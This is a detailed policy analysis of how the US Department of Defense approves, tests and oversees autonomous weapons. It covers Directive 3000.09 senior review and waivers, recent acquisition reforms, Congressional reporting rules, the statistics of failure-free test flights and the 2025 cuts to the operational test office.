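For these drones, commanders take over the acquisition decision and the cybersecurity approval, the airworthiness check is mostly dropped, and the weapons safety check gets a deadline. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09 or legal review in the memorandum, so both still apply. He allowed commanders to test non-lethal autonomous small drones in controlled environments but gave no similar permission for lethal ones.

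Some of the old rules on small drones were hard to defend. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* cites a military official who said the training standards dated from 2009 and two of the purchasing policies went further than the law required. Soldiers had been reluctant even to switch on small drones, because losing one to a gust of wind could lead to an investigation into missing property. Hegseth reclassified small drones as consumable, which fixes that problem without depriving reviewers of any evidence about autonomous weapons.

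The harder case is a drone that changes after a unit has bought it. Hegseth wants troops to be able to swap payloads and software packages, engineers to retrain models every night, and units to install updates within hours of an automated cybersecurity check. A new package could turn a drone that strikes only the tank its operator has marked into one that looks for tanks by itself. Under the directive, that drone is now a modified weapon that needs senior approval, but no milestone or large contract draws attention to the change. The secretary of the service must submit the drone for approval, but may never hear about a software package that a colonel approved. The automated cybersecurity check would not catch the change either, because the new software may be secure.

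The senior review probably did not cause much of the delay Hegseth complained about. Before the directive was reissued in 2023, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full review. The prospect of a review may have discouraged services from proposing autonomous weapons, but the review itself could not have delayed the small drones that squads lacked. The argument that designs become outdated applies much more strongly to slow requirements and budgets than to this review.

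### The overhaul of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth announced a broader reform that renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing" (Covington, *From DAS to WAS*, 2025). Acquisition officials must manage groups of related weapons together and remove redundant layers of oversight. According to JD Supra's *Department of War Launches Sweeping Realignment of Acquisition and Foreign Military Sales*, every review must now be justified by how it speeds delivery.

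This standard works well for cutting duplicated paperwork but is awkward for safety and legal reviews, which are sometimes meant to stop a delivery. Officials who run these reviews could answer that finding a fault in ten drones is quicker than recalling ten thousand. But they cannot prove in advance that reviewing a particular weapon will save time, and a review that finds no fault will look like a delay.

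The overhaul mainly changes the acquisition decision, by moving it to portfolio officials and cutting the layers above them. It does not seem to displace the senior review under Directive 3000.09. According to JD Supra's *Defense Secretary Emphasizes Speed of Acquisition and Delivery of Capabilities*, the memorandum takes precedence over existing policies that are inconsistent with it, and a programme manager might argue that a slow senior review is inconsistent with an order to speed up acquisition. But the review supplements the acquisition rules, and an official can follow both by requesting the review early. The White House also ordered an update to the directive seven months later, which would have been odd if the overhaul had already displaced it.

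### One manager for unmanned systems

Hegseth went further for drones in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (29 June 2026), which creates a manager who reports to the deputy secretary. The manager directs programmes for flying drones of up to about 600 kilograms, most unmanned boats and submarines, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and software for autonomy and swarms. Existing major defence programmes are excluded and keep their usual decision authority.

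For programmes in the portfolio, the manager's office now does work that several offices used to share. The manager refines requirements, serves as milestone decision authority, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and decides when a system is ready for mass production. This moves the acquisition decision to the manager, along with parts of the testing and safety gates. All the gates remain, and the law still limits what the manager can do.

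With a single manager, a company no longer has to satisfy four services with four safety standards, and Congress knows who is responsible for failures. The manager can also quickly halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. But the same manager must deliver drones fast and report progress every month. A manager who records a poor test result may therefore have to explain a missed production target, which a separate tester would not have to do.

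Senior review stays outside the manager's powers. The Under Secretary for Policy still leads on policy, though he must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the manager. A new executive board advises and directs the manager. It includes the vice chairman and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, who are all the voters in senior reviews except the Under Secretary for Policy, whom the deputy secretary may add to the board. The deputy secretary chairs the board, supervises the manager and can waive senior review, so a request to waive review of a late drone would go to an official who is already answerable for the delay.

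### Project Agincourt and trial by combat

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026, is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law, but giving it buying powers like those of Special Operations Command may require legislation. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests.

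Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the leaders of the project to set up the command want to consult Congress on the new powers by 31 December and have the command working by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests they may have to rely on delegated authorities because support for the command in the annual defense bill is uncertain.

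The project has not abolished any gates so far. Its leaders are to prototype a new way of buying, in which operators, developers and manufacturers work together and the department tests and fields systems rapidly. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, they wrote that the military would choose which systems to buy in larger numbers based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance". The decision to buy at scale would thus come after troops have used the weapon, whereas on the old route officials approved production first and learned from combat afterwards.

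Reformers have good reason to want combat evidence before a large purchase. Exercises cannot fully reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming every week, and a department that waits for that evidence before buying 10,000 drones may avoid buying ones that perform badly.

The objection is that using a prototype against a real enemy counts as fielding it, even if the service owns only 20 of the drones and calls them experimental. If those drones hunt for targets by themselves and no exemption applies, the three officials must approve them before the combat trial, so they cannot consider its results, which may be the most useful evidence available. The letter does not specify whose combat results it means. Results from Ukrainian units, or from weapons that need no senior review, would not raise this problem.

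The directive would also need to cover the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Special Operations Command can develop its own weapons, so the directive gives its commander the same duties as the service secretaries to test them, arrange legal reviews and submit them for senior approval. It names no other combatant command in that role. If the Autonomous Warfare Command gains similar buying powers before the department updates the directive, its commander will be able to acquire autonomous weapons without a clearly assigned duty to submit them for approval.

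Officials can combine combat trials with senior review if they keep the first approval narrow. They could let one unit use 20 drones against armoured vehicles in one area, require data from every flight, and make the service seek further approval before it buys more drones or adds targets. Under the directive, whether an earlier approval covers a changed weapon already depends partly on the weapon's missions, environments and targets, so a narrow approval would fit the existing rules. Officials would still need test results before the first mission, but only for the conditions in which that unit would fight.

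## Senior approval before development and before fielding

Unless an exemption applies, three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, whichever route a service takes to acquire it. All weapons go through testing, safety checks and legal review, but only autonomous weapons face this senior review. The procedure is published in about four pages of Directive 3000.09, but how officials apply it is mostly secret.

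### How a request reaches the three officials

The head of the organisation that wants the weapon must submit it for senior review. This is usually the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, but it can be the commander of Special Operations Command or the director of a defence agency. They should already have screened the weapon, because the directive requires them to support only systems that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. A weapon that a service's lawyers consider unlawful should therefore never reach the senior review.

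The request goes to the office of the Under Secretary for Policy, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) names the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office as the recipient.

The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which DefenseScoop (2023) described as new in the 2023 update, helps the three officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". Presumably, testers, lawyers and AI specialists read the request and raise problems before the three officials see it. The U.S. Department of Defense put the Under Secretary for Policy in charge of the group, with the power to appoint its chair and approve its charter.

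Every member of the group must be a government employee or on active duty, so manufacturers cannot sit on it. The members come from the Pentagon's central offices and the Joint Staff, and the services have no seats. The services run most of the other reviews themselves, but in this one, people outside a service examine its work.

A service can also consult the group before it submits anything, to learn what objections to expect. This is probably the easiest way to shorten the review. For example, if the group's testers want to see how a drone reacts to decoys, the service can plan that trial during design instead of learning about it a month before fielding and having to delay the weapon or argue that the trial is unnecessary.

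Three officials must all approve the system before development, and three must all approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. If they do not approve, the flow chart in DoD Directive 3000.09 ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

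The directive sets no deadline for the officials' decision and no procedure for settling a disagreement, so one official can stop a weapon by not answering. This guards against rushed approval, but it can also delay a good weapon for months even though no one has found fault with it. The department could shorten the wait, without removing any of the review, by requiring an answer within, say, 30 days of receiving a complete request. Counting silence as approval would be much riskier, because a weapon could pass without anyone having read the test results.

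### The findings before development and before fielding

The officials must verify seven things before development and seven before fielding. The table arranges them by subject, and some subjects have an entry for only one stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, the tactics and the training let them do so |
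| Time and area | The weapon should finish an attack within the time and area its users intend, or else break off or ask for input | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use together account for this risk | No separate finding |
| Failures | The design limits how likely failures are and how much harm they do | The safety and security measures are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
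| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate finding | Both are adequate, and operators and commanders use them |
| Controls and displays | No separate finding | Trained operators can understand them, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
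| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow the principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The officials mostly judge drawings and plans before development and results before fielding. In the earlier example of a loitering munition that spends an hour searching a box for one model of tank, the service has to explain before development how an operator will draw the box, what the drone will do if it finds no tank within the hour, and how it will avoid attacking a tractor or an ally's tank of the same model. Before fielding, the service has to show that ordinary soldiers draw the box correctly after normal training and understand that the drone may attack any matching tank inside it.

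The finding on test plans may save the most trouble later. If the service plans 30 test flights and the drone makes no wrong attack in any of them, the drone's true error rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out an error rate above one in a hundred, the service would need about 300 flights without a wrong attack. Officials can ask for 300 flights before development, when the service can still budget for them. Asking shortly before fielding would mean a long delay, and officials would be under pressure to accept the 30.

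The directive sets no minimum number of test flights. It requires a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a drone that might kill civilians needs stronger evidence than one that might waste a missile on a decoy. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, not the directive, oversees the setting of any numerical minimum for reliability. Before fielding, the officials verify that tests "assess" the weapon's performance, but the directive gives no score that the weapon must reach, so they have to decide whether the results are good enough.

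The findings on time and area limits and on risk to non-targets, which officials make before development, have no direct counterpart before fielding. Officials would probably consider both when they read the test and legal reports, since the directive's general policy requires tests to give confidence that a weapon keeps to its intended time and area. But only the review before development requires them to record a finding on each. A service that skips that review, or holds it when the weapon is nearly finished, loses the benefit of those findings as well as an early look at the design. Officials could make up for this by adding both questions to the review before fielding.

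The requirement for quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a drone that has started to mistake tractors for tanks, but it also makes an approved weapon easy to change. If the changes make the weapon substantially different, it needs a new review.

### The waiver

Under the 2023 text, any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text joined their titles with "and" rather than "or", which suggested that they had to ask together.

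This small change lets the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment ask the deputy secretary to waive the pre-development review, in which the under secretary has no vote. It also lets an official who wants a weapon ask for a waiver after a colleague has refused to approve it. The text requires an urgent need but does not otherwise rule this out, so the deputy secretary can override one official's refusal by granting a waiver.

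A waiver covers "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", meaning the two approvals and the findings behind them. The rest of the directive stays in force. The service must still test the weapon realistically, follow the safety and cybersecurity standards, obtain a legal review and certify that its operators have the right training. Commanders must still follow the law of war when they use the weapon, and no Pentagon official can waive that law.

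On paper, a waiver leaves every test and legal review in place, but it removes the three officials outside the service who would have checked that the service had done them properly. If a service in a hurry tested its drone only in clear weather, those officials might have noticed before the drone reached a combat unit. After a waiver, the testers and lawyers can still object within their own fields, but the directive does not require anyone to look at all their findings together before the first mission.

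There is still a strong case for a waiver. If an enemy jams every radio link along a front and only drones that can find targets on their own still get through, soldiers may die while three officials wait for a better test report. Someone has to be able to weigh that risk, and the deputy secretary is senior enough to do so and to answer for the result. But he supervises the drone portfolio manager, so he may not judge urgency neutrally.

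The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review afterwards. The deputy secretary could set such limits himself. For example, he could waive the review of a drone for one unit for three months and have the service submit the drone for approval during that time. If the drone already exists, he could waive only the approval before development and keep the one before fielding, when officials would have flight data. An unlimited waiver would save little more time at the start than a limited one, and the weapon might stay in service for years without a review.

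### What the public record shows

In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, which Human Rights Watch cites, found that no weapon was known to have gone through it.

Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver. The spokesperson's wording fits both explanations, because a weapon with a waiver is not "required" to undergo review. Horowitz later confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full review. That makes waivers the less likely explanation, because a service needs a waiver only for a weapon that would otherwise face review. Neither statement would reveal a weapon that a service had wrongly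 classified as exempt.

The department then became less open. When campaigners asked in January 2023 about past reviews, it declined to answer. More than three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

The Pentagon said in June 2026, according to NDTV, that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is accurate, troops were probably using few weapons that need senior approval, or none. But the statement does not show how many weapons senior officials had approved for development, or had approved for fielding but not yet sent to units.

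Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how many requests the officials have received or refused, what conditions they imposed, or how long they took to decide. This weakens the arguments on both sides, because reformers who think the review slows weapons down cannot say whether it takes two weeks or a year, and its defenders cannot name a drone that it made safer.

The department has good reason not to name weapons under review, since an enemy could start to prepare for them. A yearly count of requests, approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, and it would show whether the review is a real obstacle or a procedure that hardly anyone uses.

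### What Congress must be told

Congress has sought more information through the annual defence act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the reporting rules to three successive acts. The fiscal 2024 act introduced the briefings on changes to the directive and required them to include the reasons for those changes. The fiscal 2025 act added the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver, and the fiscal 2026 act added separate notice of each waiver.

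Under the newest requirement, set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the department must send the committees a written notice within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the department's reasons, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the topics the yearly reports must cover.

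The requirement to state a waiver's duration is useful because the directive sets none. Having to write "six months" or "no end date" makes an official at least consider which is justified. Congress is notified only after the decision, so a unit could receive a drone the day after the deputy secretary signs the waiver and use it for four weeks before anyone in Congress hears of it. This is reasonable for a truly urgent need, because requiring the committees' consent in advance would defeat the purpose of a waiver.

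Basumallik and colleagues note that the department does not have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly reports. They suggest requiring an update at each extension, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. These updates would take officials very little time and would make it harder for a temporary exception to become permanent unnoticed.

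Section 1061 also applies to "any successor directive", so a new version of the policy would not end the notice requirement. But the requirement covers only waivers. If a new directive exempted more weapons from senior review, officials would need fewer waivers and would send Congress fewer notices. Congress would then depend on the briefing about the changed directive to learn why the notices had declined.

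### The order to rewrite the directive

The deadline that the White House set for the update in NSPM-11, its memorandum of 5 June 2026, ran out on 3 September.

The memorandum does not mention the senior review, and its general principles could support either keeping or shortening it. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a reformer could argue that a second round of approval by three officials is one of them. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, controllable and rigorously tested. Officials who wanted to keep the review could reply that they need some way to confirm that a system meets these requirements before fielding it.

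One of its definitions could even make the rules stricter. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A drone that hunts for targets by itself because the enemy has jammed its radio link cannot meet that definition while the link is down. The 2023 directive instead requires the drone to operate only within a set time and area. The new text will have to reconcile the two approaches.

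The timetable was also awkward because the directive's drafters had to finish their rules for approving weapons a month before standard methods for testing AI were due. The same memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit those methods.

The memorandum also orders yearly reviews of the policy, which could help keep it current. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But a large weapon may take years to get from approval for development to approval for fielding, and the rules could change several times in between. Unless each new version explains how it applies to weapons already in development, a service may have to redesign a drone that met the earlier rules, or may claim that an old approval still covers the drone.

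Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In his letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. He asked about friendly fire and about harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons enter or cross their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

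Gallego's most original argument is that an enemy might trick an American drone into attacking the wrong people so that the United States loses a base. US forces depend on allies for airfields, ports and permission to fly overhead, and a host government might withdraw access after a single incident in which a drone killed civilians in its country. Gallego offered no evidence that any country was planning this, and he asked whether the department had looked into it. The argument matters for the senior review because the directive ties the standard of testing to the consequences of an unintended engagement. If those include losing a base, the drone needs harder tests against deception than it would if only the damage from its warhead counted.

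Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have strong reasons to reject a drone that might attack their own troops, but they have less direct experience of the harm a drone might do to civilians many kilometres away. They also may not learn of a rare fault until it causes an accident.

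No replacement for the directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The department could have revised the directive without announcing it. Its revised targeting doctrine became public only when Bloomberg reviewed the document, two months after its approval. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they should learn of one before the public does.

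### Proposals to put the review into law

The department created the senior review and can remove it by issuing a new directive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to change that by approving a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also includes parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force (U.S. Senate, 2026, *S. 4682*).

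The draft goes beyond the directive in several ways. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. With these records and reports, the three officials could see how similar weapons had failed before approving a new one. The draft also makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

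Other provisions may be too broad. According to Liang, they would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The directive requires such supervision only for weapons that rely on it for an exemption. If Congress applied these requirements literally to every autonomous weapon, they could forbid the drones that are most useful under jamming. A drone that ends its own attack after a set time might satisfy the requirements, but the drafters should make that clear.

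The draft also does not mention waivers, which Basumallik and colleagues say leaves it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. Without waivers, commanders would have no quick way to get an unreviewed weapon in an emergency, but granting them would require the department to read an exception into the law. Congress could resolve this by allowing waivers of limited length and requiring notice of each extension.

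Members of Congress who worry about writing rules for a fast-changing technology into law have a fair point, since Congress usually amends laws more slowly than the Pentagon can reissue a directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit it. Alternatively, Congress could put only the core of the review into law, such as who must approve a weapon and when, and leave the findings to the directive.

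The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year from enactment to update its policy. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The House version would not write the senior review into law.

Neither version had become law by early December. The House committee had approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records a motion to begin debate in the full Senate on 27 July. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a combined bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

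If the present Congress does not finish the bill, the next one will have to start again under Democrats, who won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate's text on autonomous weapons, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

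## Testing in development and under realistic conditions

The three officials who approve an autonomous weapon rely on test results from engineers, soldiers and test agencies. So do the safety boards, cybersecurity officials and lawyers who must reach their own findings before fielding. If the tests were too few or too easy, they are all working from the same weak evidence.

The Department of Defense requires verification and validation, developmental testing and operational testing on every acquisition route, even for weapons that are exempt from senior review or whose tests no Pentagon office oversees. But Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum amount of testing, so a service can make a stage very short, though it cannot skip it.

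### From the specification to the troops

Verification and validation continue throughout development. If the tank-hunting drone must recognise one model of tank from 500 metres in daylight, engineers can verify this with photographs, on a test bench and in flight. They must also validate the requirement itself, because if the enemy keeps its tanks under trees and moves them at dusk, a drone that meets the requirement can still be useless or dangerous.

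In developmental testing, engineers fly the whole drone under controlled conditions and look for its limits. They change one thing at a time to learn how much smoke the camera can see through or what the drone does when its navigation fails. Failures at this stage are useful because they are still fairly cheap to correct.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon after only the normal training. Other soldiers play an enemy who hides, jams radio links and sets out decoys. A drone that recognised every tank on the engineers' range may do badly in these tests because tired soldiers mark the wrong area for it to search.

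| Stage | What goes in | Who runs it | What comes out | Who relies on it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Requirement, design and software | The service's programme office and the manufacturer | A record of which requirements the system meets and whether they suit its use | Developmental testers, safety boards, cybersecurity officials |
| Developmental testing | Prototypes and a plan of conditions to try | The programme office, usually on a military range; the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates | A report on performance, limits and known faults | Operational testers, safety boards, lawyers |
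| Operational testing | Weapons close to the final design, trained troops, a mock enemy | The service's operational test agency; for weapons on its oversight list, the operational test director's office approves the plan and evaluates the results | An evaluation of whether ordinary units can fight with the weapon and keep it working | Officials who approve large-scale production, lawyers, senior reviewers, commanders |

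Commanders depend directly on the tests because the directive requires them to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing. If nobody flew the drone over snow, a commander should not send it to hunt tanks in snow without further work. Commanders can follow this rule only if the test report lists the conditions testers tried and somebody passes that list on to the unit.

### How learned target recognition goes wrong

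Engineers who designed older homing missiles wrote the rule for choosing a target, such as steering towards the strongest source of heat. For software that learns to recognise targets, a developer instead collects many thousands of images labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and a training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the software until its output matches the labels. The software may work very well, but engineers cannot tell from those numbers what else it will identify as a tank, so they have to test it on examples.

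Software trained to tell tanks from lorries may partly have learned to tell sand from asphalt if most of the tanks in its training images stood on sand and most of the lorries stood on roads. Testing it on more images from the same collection will not expose the mistake, because those images have the same pattern. Testers need images from places, seasons and cameras that the developer did not use, and they need to keep those images from the developer, who could otherwise train the software to pass the test.

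Civilian agencies get similar advice. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how federal agencies buy AI. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that White House budget guidance tells agencies to test AI before awarding a contract and monitor it afterwards. Agencies have struggled to do either, partly because AI systems vary so widely.

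Unfamiliar terrain causes trouble even without an enemy. Snow can hide a tank's outline, and a type of harvester missing from the training images may look more like a tank than like anything else the software has a label for. The software will usually still produce an answer, sometimes with a high confidence score. Owen Daniels of CSET, in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), argues that nobody can exercise proper judgment over a military AI system without understanding its operating boundaries. Testers find those boundaries by flying the drone until it starts to make mistakes, but a test designed to produce a high score will leave out the conditions that cause them.

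Enemies will also look for the software's mistakes. The directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, so a drone that dives into a wooden tank has failed even if all its parts worked. Enemy action also makes the failure rate hard to estimate. Suppose one pattern of camouflage netting makes the software mistake a bus for a tank, and the pattern appears by chance in one flight out of a thousand. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every day. Random test flights will probably miss such a weakness, so the service also needs a team whose job is to fool the drone, with enough time to learn from its first attempts.

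Some failures appear only when systems work together. For example, ten drones might share what they see, with each programmed to lower its threshold for attacking when a neighbour reports a tank. If one drone mistook a barn for a tank, its false report could spread through the group until all ten attacked the barn, even though each drone had passed its tests alone. The directive requires analysis of such "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers cannot try every arrangement of drones, but they can at least fly them in groups as large as those the troops will use, alongside the other equipment that will send them data.

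### What "no failures observed" can prove

The earlier figures for 30 and 300 clean test flights come from a short calculation. Suppose that the drone attacks something it should not in a fraction p of its flights. If the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong attack in n flights is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

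(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A drone with a failure rate above this bound would fail at least once in more than 95 out of 100 such tests.

| Flights, all without a wrong attack | Failure rate the test supports | Wrong attacks still possible in 10,000 missions | Time needed at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
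| 30 | Below about 1 in 10 | About 1,000 | 2 days |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | About 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | 150 days |

"No failures observed" can be a truthful summary of 300 test flights or of 3,000, and an official who reads only that summary cannot tell how many were flown. The shorter test is much easier for a bad drone to pass. A drone that makes a wrong attack on average once in every 200 flights has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without one, but less than a one in three million chance of completing 3,000.

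A single failure in n flights raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The service would need some 4,750 flights to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A programme office that has just finished 3,000 flights will be reluctant to fly more. It may well argue that the failure was a fluke, or fix the fault and still count the other 2,999 flights. Fixing the fault is sensible, but it changes the drone slightly, so somebody has to judge how many of the earlier flights still count.

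A drone with 300 clean flights may have a true failure rate of one in a million, but officials can't conclude that from the flights alone. Engineers may have other good reasons to trust it, such as long experience with a similar weapon. For some uses, a failure rate below 1 in 100 may be good enough. If the alternative is an artillery barrage on the same field, a drone that goes wrong once in 100 missions could easily kill fewer bystanders.

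Testers can also easily overstate reliability by counting images instead of missions. In an hour's search, the drone might examine 200 objects. If it mistakes one object in 1,000 for a tank, and the errors are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false identification per mission. Classifying 3,000 images correctly is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than completing 3,000 missions without a false identification.

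Flights are also not always independent. Three hundred flights over ten sites, with the same tank parked in the same place at each, may be closer to ten trials than to 300. If the drone's success depends entirely on the site, success at all ten sites does not rule out failure at about one site in four.

The bound on the failure rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 60 of 3,000 failure-free flights were over snow, those 60 alone support a bound of only about 5 per cent for snow, fifty times the bound for the whole test. If no flights were over a town, the test gives no statistical assurance about towns. Officials who want to use the overall figure should ask for the number of flights in each important condition, a list that would fit on half a page.

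### Why someone else runs the final test

Whoever runs a test has a good deal of power over the result, because they pick the sites, decide how hard the mock enemy may try, and rule on which flights count. Suppose that the drone attacks a tractor on three of 300 flights, and the programme office discards those three because the tractors were not supposed to be there. The report will then show 297 flights without a mistaken attack. The office may sincerely believe that this is fair, but a manager with a delivery date and a manufacturer with a contract at stake both have reasons to see it that way.

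Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, in 1983 so that someone else would make such judgments. The amendment to establish it passed the Senate by 91 votes to 5. Congress's reasons for creating the office included the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the officials who buy weapons. For most major programmes, the law forbids full-scale production until the director has reported on the operational tests.

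Using an outside test office also has drawbacks. The office gains nothing from early delivery, so it may ask for more flights than a sensible commander would. If it gets involved late, it may demand tests that the programme has no money for. Bringing the testers in earlier would solve most of this. Merging them with the programme would remove the delay, but they would lose their independence.

### The cuts of 2025

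On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian positions, 15 military staff and no more than one senior executive. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave most civilian staff notice within a week, put the office's senior executives on leave at once and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a video reported by DefenseScoop, he said the change would help troops "get what they need faster".

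Counts of the office's staff before the cuts vary. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The lawmakers' letter gives 126 authorised civilian positions and attributes the figure to the main study of the cuts, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but the positions listed in that study's appendix add up to 89. By any of these counts, the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian positions in a few weeks. It has since recovered some of them, as the table from GAO shows (the totals are sums of the rows).

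| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Staffing has recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment is nearly back to its old size, but land warfare, which presumably includes many of the drones that hunt tanks, has five positions, down from 19.

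The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian in the four warfare areas rose from roughly four before the cuts to roughly six in January 2026, not counting military staff or the lost contractors. The staff who evaluate individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the contractor that held the data had its contract stopped.

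GAO found that the changes to the office had streamlined some processes, and the old list may have included programmes that did not need a second Pentagon review. If the office had dropped its safest programmes and kept its experts on the riskiest, it might have lost little. But the people doing the work described a different outcome, and the lawmakers complained that by May 2026 the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation affected its testing. An internal review may well exist, since Hegseth cited one, but outsiders cannot check whether it compared the savings with the consequences of missed faults.

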